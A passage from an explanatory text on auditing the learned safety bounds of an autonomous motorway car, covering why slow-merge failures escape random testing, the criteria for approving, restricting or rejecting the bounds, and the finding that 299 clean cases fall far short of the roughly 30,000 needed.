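The 12 failures happened because the car behind gains on a car that joins slowly. In the earlier example of a car joining 6 m/s slower than the traffic, the gap shrank by 0.4 seconds, which would reduce a 1.1-second gap to 0.7 seconds. Step two could easily miss this fault. If one random case in 50 had such a slow start, and one in seven of those also had a gap below 1.4 seconds, only about one case in 350 would show it. The program came across it far more often, because joining slowly into a short gap saves time.

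The maximum acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure could do, and someone has to set it before testing begins. Once it is set, the following criteria are reasonable.

The learned bounds can be approved only if the random cases and the cases chosen by the program each produce no more failures than the auditor allowed in advance, which may be none. The cases must cover every condition of use, and any remaining false prohibitions must not create dangers of their own, such as leaving a car stranded at the end of a slip road.

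**Restricted use** is suitable when all the known failures occur in conditions that the program can recognise in time, and it has a safe alternative. It is also suitable when the bounds have passed every test, but there were too few cases to show that they meet the required failure rate.

The auditor should reject the learned bounds if the failures have no recognisable pattern, if independent experts disagree about actions the program will take often, or if no safe fallback exists. The auditor should also reject bounds that pass only on cases their developers have already used to correct them.

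The motorway car qualifies for restricted use at best. If the required rate is one unacceptable merge in 10,000, approval to operate without a human driver would require about 30,000 clean cases chosen by the program itself, and the record has 299.
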